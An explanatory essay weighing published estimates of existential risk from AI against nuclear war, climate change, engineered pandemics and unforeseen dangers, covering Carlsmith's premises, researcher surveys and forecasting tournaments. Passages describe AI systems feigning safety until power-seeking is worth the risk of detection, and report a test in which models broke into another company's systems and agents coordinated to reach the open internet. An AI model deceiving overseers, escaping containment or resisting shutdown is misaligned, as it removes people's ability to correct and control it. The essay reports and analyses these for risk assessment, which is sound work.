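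Survivors might still never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Ord wrote in a comment on the EA Forum that, for risks such as nuclear war and supervolcanic eruptions, he allowed for this with a working assumption that civilisation is about ten times as likely to collapse as humanity is to go extinct directly, and that humanity would have a 90 percent chance of recovering from a collapse. The 10 percent chance of not recovering then adds about as much risk as direct extinction, which roughly doubles the total.

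For nuclear war, this divides Ord's 1 in 1,000 into a 1 in 2,000 chance of direct extinction and an equal chance of permanent collapse, which implies a 1 in 200 chance of any collapse. With those inputs, the total depends on the chance of recovery:

| Chance of recovery after a collapse | Existential risk from nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 0.055 percent |
| 90 percent (Ord's assumption) | 0.1 percent |
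| 50 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 0 percent | 0.55 percent |

Ord thinks that rebuilding would be easier and faster the second time. A critic in the same discussion replied that the knowledge we left behind would at best help survivors get as far as we did. The critic added that they would have fewer fossil fuels and less phosphorus for fertiliser, and that each further collapse would use up more. Neither side can point to a precedent, because no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed. Pessimism about recovery could raise Ord's estimate five- or sixfold, but the estimate would approach 10 percent only if collapse were also much more likely.

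A nuclear war could also do lasting harm without a global collapse. One commenter on Grilo's estimate argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A war that destroyed several major powers could end international cooperation, release stocks of biological weapons, or leave a dictatorship in lasting control of the world, partly through its control of AI. Grilo asked for evidence on the bioweapons and suggested that the chance of a permanent dictatorship arising this way might be below 1 in 100 million this century. Researchers have hardly studied these paths, so a large estimate and such a tiny one are both difficult to defend.

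### Climate change

For climate change, the chain runs from emissions to warming, to damage, to societies failing to cope. Ord argued in 2024 that the first two links had become less worrying since he wrote his book. Many of the most alarming predictions assumed the highest of four standard emissions pathways, RCP 8.5, but the world is now heading for somewhere between the two lowest.

The second link depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Without feedbacks such as extra water vapour, doubling would cause about 1.2°C of warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) long gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, which left about a one in six chance of more than 4.5°C. Its sixth assessment narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C and put the chance of more than 5°C at 5 percent. Ord points out that lower emissions reduced the actual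 danger, while the narrower range changed only what we know about it. Both changes lower the probability of the extreme warming that accounted for much of the existential risk.

Some extreme climate outcomes remain possible. In a model by Schneider and colleagues (2019), a type of low cloud that reflects sunlight disappears at 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about three times today's level, adding another 8°C of warming. The researchers stressed how uncertain this result is. Thawing permafrost could also release methane. Kemp and colleagues (2022) called the worst outcomes "dangerously unexplored" and argued that climate change could make other global threats worse.

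The argument that climate change is an existential risk is weakest at the step from severe damage to permanent loss. Warming could cause famine and force huge numbers of people to move, but nobody has described a convincing way for it to make every region uninhabitable this century. Warming is also gradual, and the National Academies' committee points out that this leaves time to adapt, unlike the sudden cooling after a nuclear war. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction very low. Better climate data can lower Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 only by a limited amount, because most of it was already an allowance for unknown mechanisms.

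### Engineered pandemics

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, more than thirty times his estimate for nuclear war. Yet Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) judged extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, though not impossible. Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse, but that alone would explain the large gap between the two assessments only if collapse were far more likely than extinction.

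For a human-made pandemic to cause human extinction, someone would have to make or obtain a suitable pathogen and release it, by accident or on purpose. The disease would then have to spread worldwide despite every countermeasure, kill almost everyone it infects and reach isolated communities. Reaching those communities is the hardest step. By one estimate, diseases brought by Europeans killed about 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas, yet many of those peoples survived. Disease contributed to only 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

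A pandemic could do further harm by breaking down the systems people depend on. Gopal and colleagues (2023) describe one hypothetical outbreak that spreads so fast that food, water and power supplies fail, and another that infects most people before anyone notices it. Either could end civilisation without killing everyone, so the existential risk from engineered pandemics also depends on how likely civilisation would be to recover.

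The main reason for a higher estimate is that people, unlike germs, can choose their targets and learn from failure. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out deadly nerve gas attacks. Several major states have run large biological weapons programmes.

Such groups are rare, but more people are gaining access to the technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person able to attempt such an attack has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying. With a thousand such people, we should expect about one attempt every thousand years, and with a hundred thousand, about one a decade. Most attempts would probably fail, so the example is a better guide to how fast the danger can grow than to how large it is now.

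Steinhardt warns against raising an estimate simply because a technology is new, since none of the many technologies in history has caused a comparable catastrophe. But engineered pathogens are new organisms that copy themselves, like the germs that caused such catastrophes in the worst epidemics.

Grilo's statistical analysis of wars found extinction astronomically unlikely, but the same kind of analysis of epidemics did not, because the probability of higher death tolls fell too slowly. Grilo still guesses that the yearly extinction risk from natural pandemics is below 1 in 10 billion, partly because many of the deaths in the data came from the one-off spread of Old World diseases to the Americas. Anyone who makes that adjustment for natural disease should also allow that human-designed pathogens could make extreme death tolls more likely than the data suggest.

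Ord thinks developments since 2020 have both raised and lowered the pandemic risk. Covid showed that scientists could produce several vaccines within a year, although experts had expected the first to take at least two. Ord is also hopeful about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which can reveal an unknown pathogen, and about cleaner indoor air, which works against many diseases. But countries divided along political lines after a few months of cooperation, and Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous continued much as before, and AI may make harmful knowledge easier to use.

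Mirror bacteria are another possible danger. Most of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and scientists might eventually build bacteria whose molecules all have the opposite form. In 2024 a large group of biologists warned that predators and immune systems would probably fail to control such bacteria, which could then spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The group called for a halt to research that could lead to mirror bacteria.

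Mirror bacteria would weaken the argument that people in shelters could survive a biological disaster. The bacteria might live in soil or water without human hosts, so people who waited out the first wave could emerge into the same danger, with crops and livestock also at risk. The warning about mirror bacteria rests on reasoning about organisms that nobody had yet built, and the call to halt work on them came while they could still be prevented. The warning strengthens the case that a biological disaster could reach everyone, but it doesn't support a particular probability.

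### Dangers nobody has listed

The residual category covers unforeseen risks, including technologies that nobody has invented yet and effects of existing ones that nobody has noticed. Researchers cannot trace the steps by which such a danger would lead to catastrophe or look for the weakest step. Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on the risk from unknown natural hazards but not on these risks, because humanity has had technology that could plausibly destroy it for only about eighty years. By the 1-in-10 standard applied earlier to natural risks, surviving those eighty years limits the yearly rate to at most 2.9 percent, which would still allow a 94 percent risk over a century.

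A long run of harmless inventions is compatible with a substantial risk from future ones, so counting them doesn't help much in estimating that risk. As an illustration, if each major invention had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity, we would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving the first thousand. A hundred more inventions this century would then carry a combined risk of 9.5 percent.

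One contributor to the EA Forum put the chance of extinction from all known risks except AI at less than 0.01 percent over the next century, mainly because a few people in bunkers could survive almost anything. They thought the risk from unknown dangers could be as high as 10 percent. When a commenter asked about mirror life, the contributor said the post should have mentioned it and called it the greatest biological risk they knew of, though still a low one.

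One argument for giving unknown dangers more weight than known ones is that known risks look small partly because people have studied them and found that some step on the way to catastrophe is unlikely. Some are also small because people worked to reduce them. Nobody has done either for a danger that nobody has thought of. The list of known risks also changes quickly. No list made in 1900 would have included nuclear weapons, and many made only a few years ago left out mirror life.

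Grilo gives three reasons for a lower figure. First, we know nothing about a completely unknown danger, so it should not move our best guess up or down. Second, estimates of extreme risks usually fall when someone studies them closely. Third, when researchers find that a well-understood part of a risk is small, supporters of a high estimate tend to turn to parts that nobody understands. The first argument is weak for estimates near zero, which have far more room to rise than to fall. The other two are better reasons for caution, because when closer study removes risk from one category, people can add any amount of it to a category that nobody can examine.

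The limited time is also a reason for a lower estimate of the risk from dangers that are unknown today. For such a danger to cause a catastrophe this century, it would have to be discovered and become practical, and defences against it would have to fail, all within a few decades. This is possible, since nuclear weapons were used in war less than seven years after the discovery of fission, but many technologies take much longer to develop.

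These arguments do not establish a probability. Once researchers identify a danger, though, its probability should move from the allowance for unforeseen risks to its own entry on the list. Anyone who adds mirror life to an old list without lowering that allowance may count the same danger twice.

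## Where do the estimates of AI risk come from?

No AI system has come close to causing an existential catastrophe, and the systems that worry people most don't exist yet, so estimates of AI risk depend on argument and judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists estimates from 0 percent, by the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano are in between, at 10 to 20 percent and 46 percent. Many of the people listed gave no date for the catastrophe, and they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

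Nobody can check bare numbers like these. Researchers have tried to improve on them by splitting the catastrophe into steps, surveying large numbers of experts, having people who disagree debate each other, and looking for precedents.

### Multiplying conditional steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, accurately model what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises about what happens by 2070.

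| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 20.8 percent |
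| Some systems in use do seek power this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 13.5 percent |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40 percent because training might remove much of the visible power-seeking, and tests would expose many of the remaining problems before release. But a system might pretend to be safer than it is, and competition might push companies to take risks knowingly. The fifth premise, that failures causing a trillion dollars of damage would go on to end human control, also got 40 percent. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control, but damage on that scale would mean people had already failed to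 prevent a great deal.

Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk is unstable. It ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the central estimate to more than 10 percent without publishing new values for the premises.

The product of the six probabilities could rise even if AI became no harder to control. If the first two premises were certain and the other four probabilities stayed the same, the product would be 9.9 percent. The second premise already looks more likely than it did in 2021, because AI companies now compete to build agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

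A common objection is that multiplying many steps together makes the estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, and these underestimates compound when the steps are multiplied. Six steps at 99 percent give 94 percent, but six at 90 percent give 53 percent. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, we would know that they were very capable and that our safeguards had failed, so the next step should look more likely than it does today.

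Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and the product was still about 5 percent. He didn't think this was much of a check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six-premise version. He also pointed out that a short argument can have the opposite fault of hiding conditions that all have to hold.

The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. It omits cases in which someone might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system without all the listed abilities might seek power. Carlsmith therefore called the product a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Even then, the estimate would exclude people using AI to seize power and AI failures that involve no power-seeking.

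Some of his doubts were reasons for a lower number. The argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. The people he discussed it with most were also heavily selected for being worried about AI.

The same chain can give a much lower answer, depending on how the analyst treats uncertainty about each step. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting competition, applied it to the risk from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The essay assumes that someone has built AGI and sets no deadline for the risk. Forty-two people from online communities interested in the subject estimated each step, and their average answers multiply to 18.7 percent. But the essay's headline estimate is 1.6 percent, because one unlikely step is enough to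 make the product small, and most combinations of plausible values include at least one.

A two-step example shows what has happened. Suppose each step is equally likely to have a true probability of 10 or 90 percent. The product is then 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent, with equal chances. The risk is below 10 percent in three of the four cases, but the average is 25 percent, the same as the product of the two 50 percent averages. Someone who can't tell which case is real should use the average. So the essay gives a good reason to think we may live in a low-risk world, but if the uncertainties about the steps are independent, it gives no reason to lower the overall probability from 18.7 percent.

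More evidence about individual steps would help. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's premises as claims that researchers can investigate, such as whether AI systems know when they are in training and whether they develop goals that conflict with ours. Experiments can help test these early steps. The fifth premise, about humanity losing power for good, is much harder to study in advance.

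### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent saw at most one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Probability that this outcome comes from | 2022 median and mean | 2023 median and mean | Answers in 2023 |
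|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5 and 15.7 percent | 5 and 16.2 percent | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10 and 20.5 percent | 10 and 19.4 percent | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | (new in 2023) | 5 and 14.4 percent | 655 |

The means are two or three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason as in the example with two steps, but a few respondents who are almost certain of disaster then have a large effect on the result. The choice between mean and median affects how AI compares with the other risks. On the first question, the median is 5 percent, half of Ord's 10 percent, while the mean is over 15 percent.

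The answers are not very consistent. Respondents who considered only extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as those who considered extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so can't be more likely. In another question, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was only 9 percent, down from 14 percent in 2022. Respondents may have given less probability to the worst outcome because they had to divide it among several, including good ones.

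These may still be the latest published results from the series. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, mentions a fourth survey in 2024, with results "coming soon".

Only 15 percent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part in the survey. Critics, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, think the results overstate the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could bias the risk estimate in either direction, because people who expect very powerful AI may expect great benefits or great danger from it.

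Selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event on existential risk from AI, using an adapted version of the first question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, three times that of the AI researchers. The slightly different wording and the large improvements in AI during the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be more worried about the risk than most.

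Building AI systems does not make someone an expert on their long-term dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. A low estimate from such an expert may mean that they considered those ideas and rejected them, or that they don't know them.

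A smaller, more recent poll also found wide disagreement. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to give a number.

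### Asking the language models

In the same month, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of the three survey questions, word for word. Kauk queried each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The middle 90 percent of the human researchers fell between 0 and 70 percent.

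The models that gave these 241 judgements were trained on much of the same text, which probably included Grace and colleagues' results and other published estimates. Eighteen percent of their explanations mention surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Many of the models also share a developer, and developers shape how their models answer sensitive questions. The judgements are therefore not independent, and their average is a less precise measure of such models' answers than its standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which assumes independence, would suggest. An error in the shared text would affect every model, and adding more models wouldn't average it out.

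The models' estimates have also moved closer together over time. Their standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones, while the average hardly changed. Newer models may draw on better evidence, but the narrower spread could also be a result of their training data and methods becoming more alike.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain by copying alone. Kauk suggests that capable models might have some insight into their own abilities, but adds that the data don't establish this. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the models' uncertainty ranges. About 88 percent of the answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, which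 is also a prominent theme in human writing on the subject.

### Two groups that couldn't persuade each other

Averages don't show why people disagree. To look for the reasons, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

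The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk from AI before 2100.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent. At the end the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent, the second still more than 160 times the first. The discussions didn't cause all of these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because the public and policymakers were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

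The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work.

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

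The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so the longer period explains only part of the agreement. Still, someone who gives a low figure for 2100 doesn't necessarily think AI is safe.

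The two groups reached these forecasts from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group began with the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others.

Evidence before 2030 would narrow the disagreement only slightly. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. With a typical good crux, a sceptic who starts at 1 percent sees a 20 percent chance of a warning sign. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.4 percent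 if the sign appeared and fall to 0.4 percent otherwise.

The ordinary average of the two final medians is about 10 percent, which happens to match Ord's estimate, while their geometric mean is about 1.5 percent. Neither figure measures expert opinion, because the organisers chose the participants for their disagreement. The average would have been lower with more sceptics.

### Which precedents are relevant?

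Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question, and then adjust for the differences. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried this for AI that surpasses humans. The table gives some of the results for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids, supernovae and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056 percent | 0.005 percent |
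| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people, extrapolated from smaller incidents | 0 to 0.10 percent | 0.07 percent |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 0 to 67 percent | 6.7 percent |

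The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Each reference class has an obvious weakness. Other proposed causes of extinction are a natural comparison because they show how hard it is to kill everyone, but an asteroid can't plan or respond to our defences, as an AI might. This class is also a poor choice for comparing AI with the other risks, because using it means assuming from the start that AI is much like them.

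Arguments about AI risk often compare AI with an intelligent species, a comparison that captures AI's ability to plan. But Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice, so intelligence alone doesn't bring that kind of power. Chimpanzees also had no control over how humans evolved, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI.

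The estimate based on earlier inventions depends mostly on a starting assumption and on how many inventions are counted. None of those inventions has caused human extinction. Under Freitas-Groff's assumption, *n* such inventions imply an estimated risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1) for the next one. That is 4.5 percent after ten inventions and 0.5 percent after a hundred. There is no objective rule for deciding which inventions once looked threatening enough to count.

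Humanity's long survival is strong evidence that natural risks are low, but it is almost no evidence that the risk from AI is low, because ChatGPT was released only about four years ago. By the 1-in-10 standard used earlier, surviving four years rules out only a yearly risk above 44 percent, which puts effectively no limit on the risk over a century.

A longer record would not solve the problem, because the main worry about AI is future systems more capable than today's, and surviving weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. Carlsmith adds that a dangerous system with long-term goals might behave well for years because seeking power openly was not yet worth the risk of detection. During that time, we could not tell it from a safe system by its good behaviour.

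Counting earlier inventions as part of the record also gives only a loose limit on the risk. Freitas-Groff calculated how high the chance of extinction per invention would have to be for our survival to date to have been less than 1 percent likely. The answer ranged from 5.5 to 49 percent, depending on which inventions counted as threatening.

### Estimates from 2026

Several AI researchers gave high estimates in 2026. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton agreed that 10 percent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

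*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, apparently without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate could be much lower if he thinks such measures are likely.

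A 10 percent risk over ten years is a much stronger claim than Ord's 10 percent over a hundred. At a constant hazard rate, it would mean a 65 percent risk over a century. But if almost all the danger falls in the next decade, the risk over the century could be little more than 10 percent.

Other specialists reject the forecasts or the reasoning behind them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, said that making a deadly virus takes far more than a design, because the temperature, sequence and environment all have to be right. His objection is a reason to think one route to extinction is less likely, but it doesn't rule out others.

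The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, polled AI experts and superforecasters in the spring of 2026. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article gives their median estimates of the chance that AI causes the death of at least 10 percent of humanity.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| Superforecasters | 0.1 percent | 0.88 percent | 2.4 percent |

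When the forecasters assumed rapid AI progress, both groups' estimates roughly doubled. The superforecasters' estimate of 2.4 percent is only slightly higher than the 2.13 percent estimated for a similar outcome in the 2022 tournament, although AI had advanced a great deal in between.

The poll came before OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to get access to the open internet. The sceptics in the 2023 project had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. An escape from a test environment is closer to the crux of an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown than anything they had seen in 2023, though it is not the same thing.

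### What each figure counts

| Source | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5 percent, later over 10 | Existential catastrophe through power-seeking AI, excluding misuse | 2070 |
| Grace and colleagues | Median 5 percent, mean 14.4 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment through AI advances | 100 years |
| Kauk | Median 10 percent | The same outcome | None |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 0.12 and 20 percent | Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 |
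| Freitas-Groff | 0.01 to 17 percent | Extinction | 2070 |
| Insider.gr | 2.4 and 5 percent | Death of at least 10 percent of humanity | 2100 |

These estimates differ most in whether they count disempowerment. If AI took permanent control but left billions of people alive and prosperous, Carlsmith would very probably count it as an existential catastrophe, and Grace and colleagues' wording would cover it too. Rosenberg and colleagues would not count it, because their definition of collapse required a population below one million, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. One reader of their report, who otherwise shared the concerned group's view, thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Similarly, Freitas-Groff's reference classes give an average chance of extinction between 0.03 and 4 percent, but suggest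 that AI would on average control 16 to 26 percent of the resources that humans now have.

The estimates may also differ in whether they count misuse. Carlsmith's excludes a scenario in which a dictator uses obedient AI to take permanent control of the world, but a respondent to Grace and colleagues' first question could reasonably have included it.

"Catastrophic" can also refer to something far smaller. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI and judged that 18 of them each had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The threshold for "catastrophic" was about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, and a million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's poll.

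## Do the other risks together rival AI in published estimates?

The fairest comparison uses estimates that the same people made for AI and the other risks, covering the same outcome and period. Few such sets exist. Toby Ord puts the other risks at about 8.7 percent in total, close to his 10 percent for AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters rated AI far more likely than the other named sources to cause extinction, but far less likely to cause a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

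### Ord's estimates

The table gives Ord's 2020 estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Aird lists most of them, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses the less familiar entries.

| Source | Ord's estimate | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
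| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million | 0.0001 |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in a billion | 0.0000001 |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 17 |

If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of escaping all ten non-AI sources is

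(29/30)² × 49/50 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.913,

leaving out the last two, which are too small to affect the result. The non-AI risk is therefore about 8.7 percent. The chance of escaping AI as well is 0.9 × 0.913, or 0.822, which makes the total risk 17.8 percent. That is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. He also expects most of the risks to be positively correlated, which would bring the total down a little.

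Subtracting 10 percentage points for AI from the rounded total leaves 6.7 percent for everything else. This is two points too low, partly because of the rounding and partly because some futures contain both an AI catastrophe and another one.

Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and "other" risks account for 8.4 of the 8.7 percentage points. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and all the natural risks together add the remaining 0.3.

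Two of those three entries are categories, not single hazards. "Other" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. These five dangers add up to 2 percent, an average of 0.4 percent each, so Ord must think at least one of them is about four times as dangerous as nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls this surprising, and suggests that 1 in 1,000 is too high for other environmental damage, such as overpopulation or the loss of species. The non-AI total falls to 5.6 percent without the entry for unforeseen risks, and to 3.6 percent without "other" risks as well, which is a little over a third of the figure for AI.

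Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The next table applies that factor to only some of the entries.

| Change to Ord's figures | AI | All other risks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 percent | 8.7 percent |
| Engineered pandemics tripled | 10 percent | 15.0 percent |
| "Other" risks tripled | 10 percent | 12.4 percent |
| The seven smallest entries all tripled | 10 percent | 9.3 percent |
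| All non-AI entries divided by three | 10 percent | 3.0 percent |
| AI tripled | 30 percent | 8.7 percent |
| AI divided by three | 3.3 percent | 8.7 percent |

Tripling any one of the three large non-AI estimates would make the combined risk from everything else higher than the risk from AI. Even raising engineered pandemics from 1 in 30 to 1 in 21 would be enough. Tripling the estimates for nuclear war, climate change and all the other small risks at once would still leave the total below AI.

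If each of the four largest entries could equally well be a third of Ord's figure, the same as it, or three times as high, there are 81 combinations. The other risks add up to more than AI in 44 of them and less in 37. Ord's numbers therefore don't establish which side is larger, and according to the commentary, even a factor of three is too narrow a range for most of his estimates.

His estimates also assume that humanity will respond to these dangers as they become clearer. The 10 percent for AI is the risk he thinks would remain after much work to make AI safe. Someone who expects less of a response has reason to raise the figures for AI and engineered pandemics, but not the one for supervolcanoes. Whether AI's risk then grows or shrinks relative to the others depends on which risks the response would have reduced most.

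### How the tournament worked

Ord's estimates are one person's judgments. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* counts among them 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. A commenter on the results said that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

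Participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, which discussed the questions and summarised the best arguments on each side. Prizes went to people whose arguments improved other people's forecasts.

Rewarding people for correctly predicting extinction is hard because no one would be alive to pay or be paid. The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that events would settle within a few years. For later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more the closer those predictions were.

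The people who did best at this gave lower estimates. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, had a median of 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts. The best scorers also gave lower estimates for the other risks, so their AI figure can't be compared with everyone else's figures for nuclear war or pandemics.

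Nobody debated the deadliest pandemics. The funders worried that the discussion might produce dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about them only in surveys before and after the tournament, without requesting reasons. By the second survey, only 7 of the 14 biological-risk experts were still taking part, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

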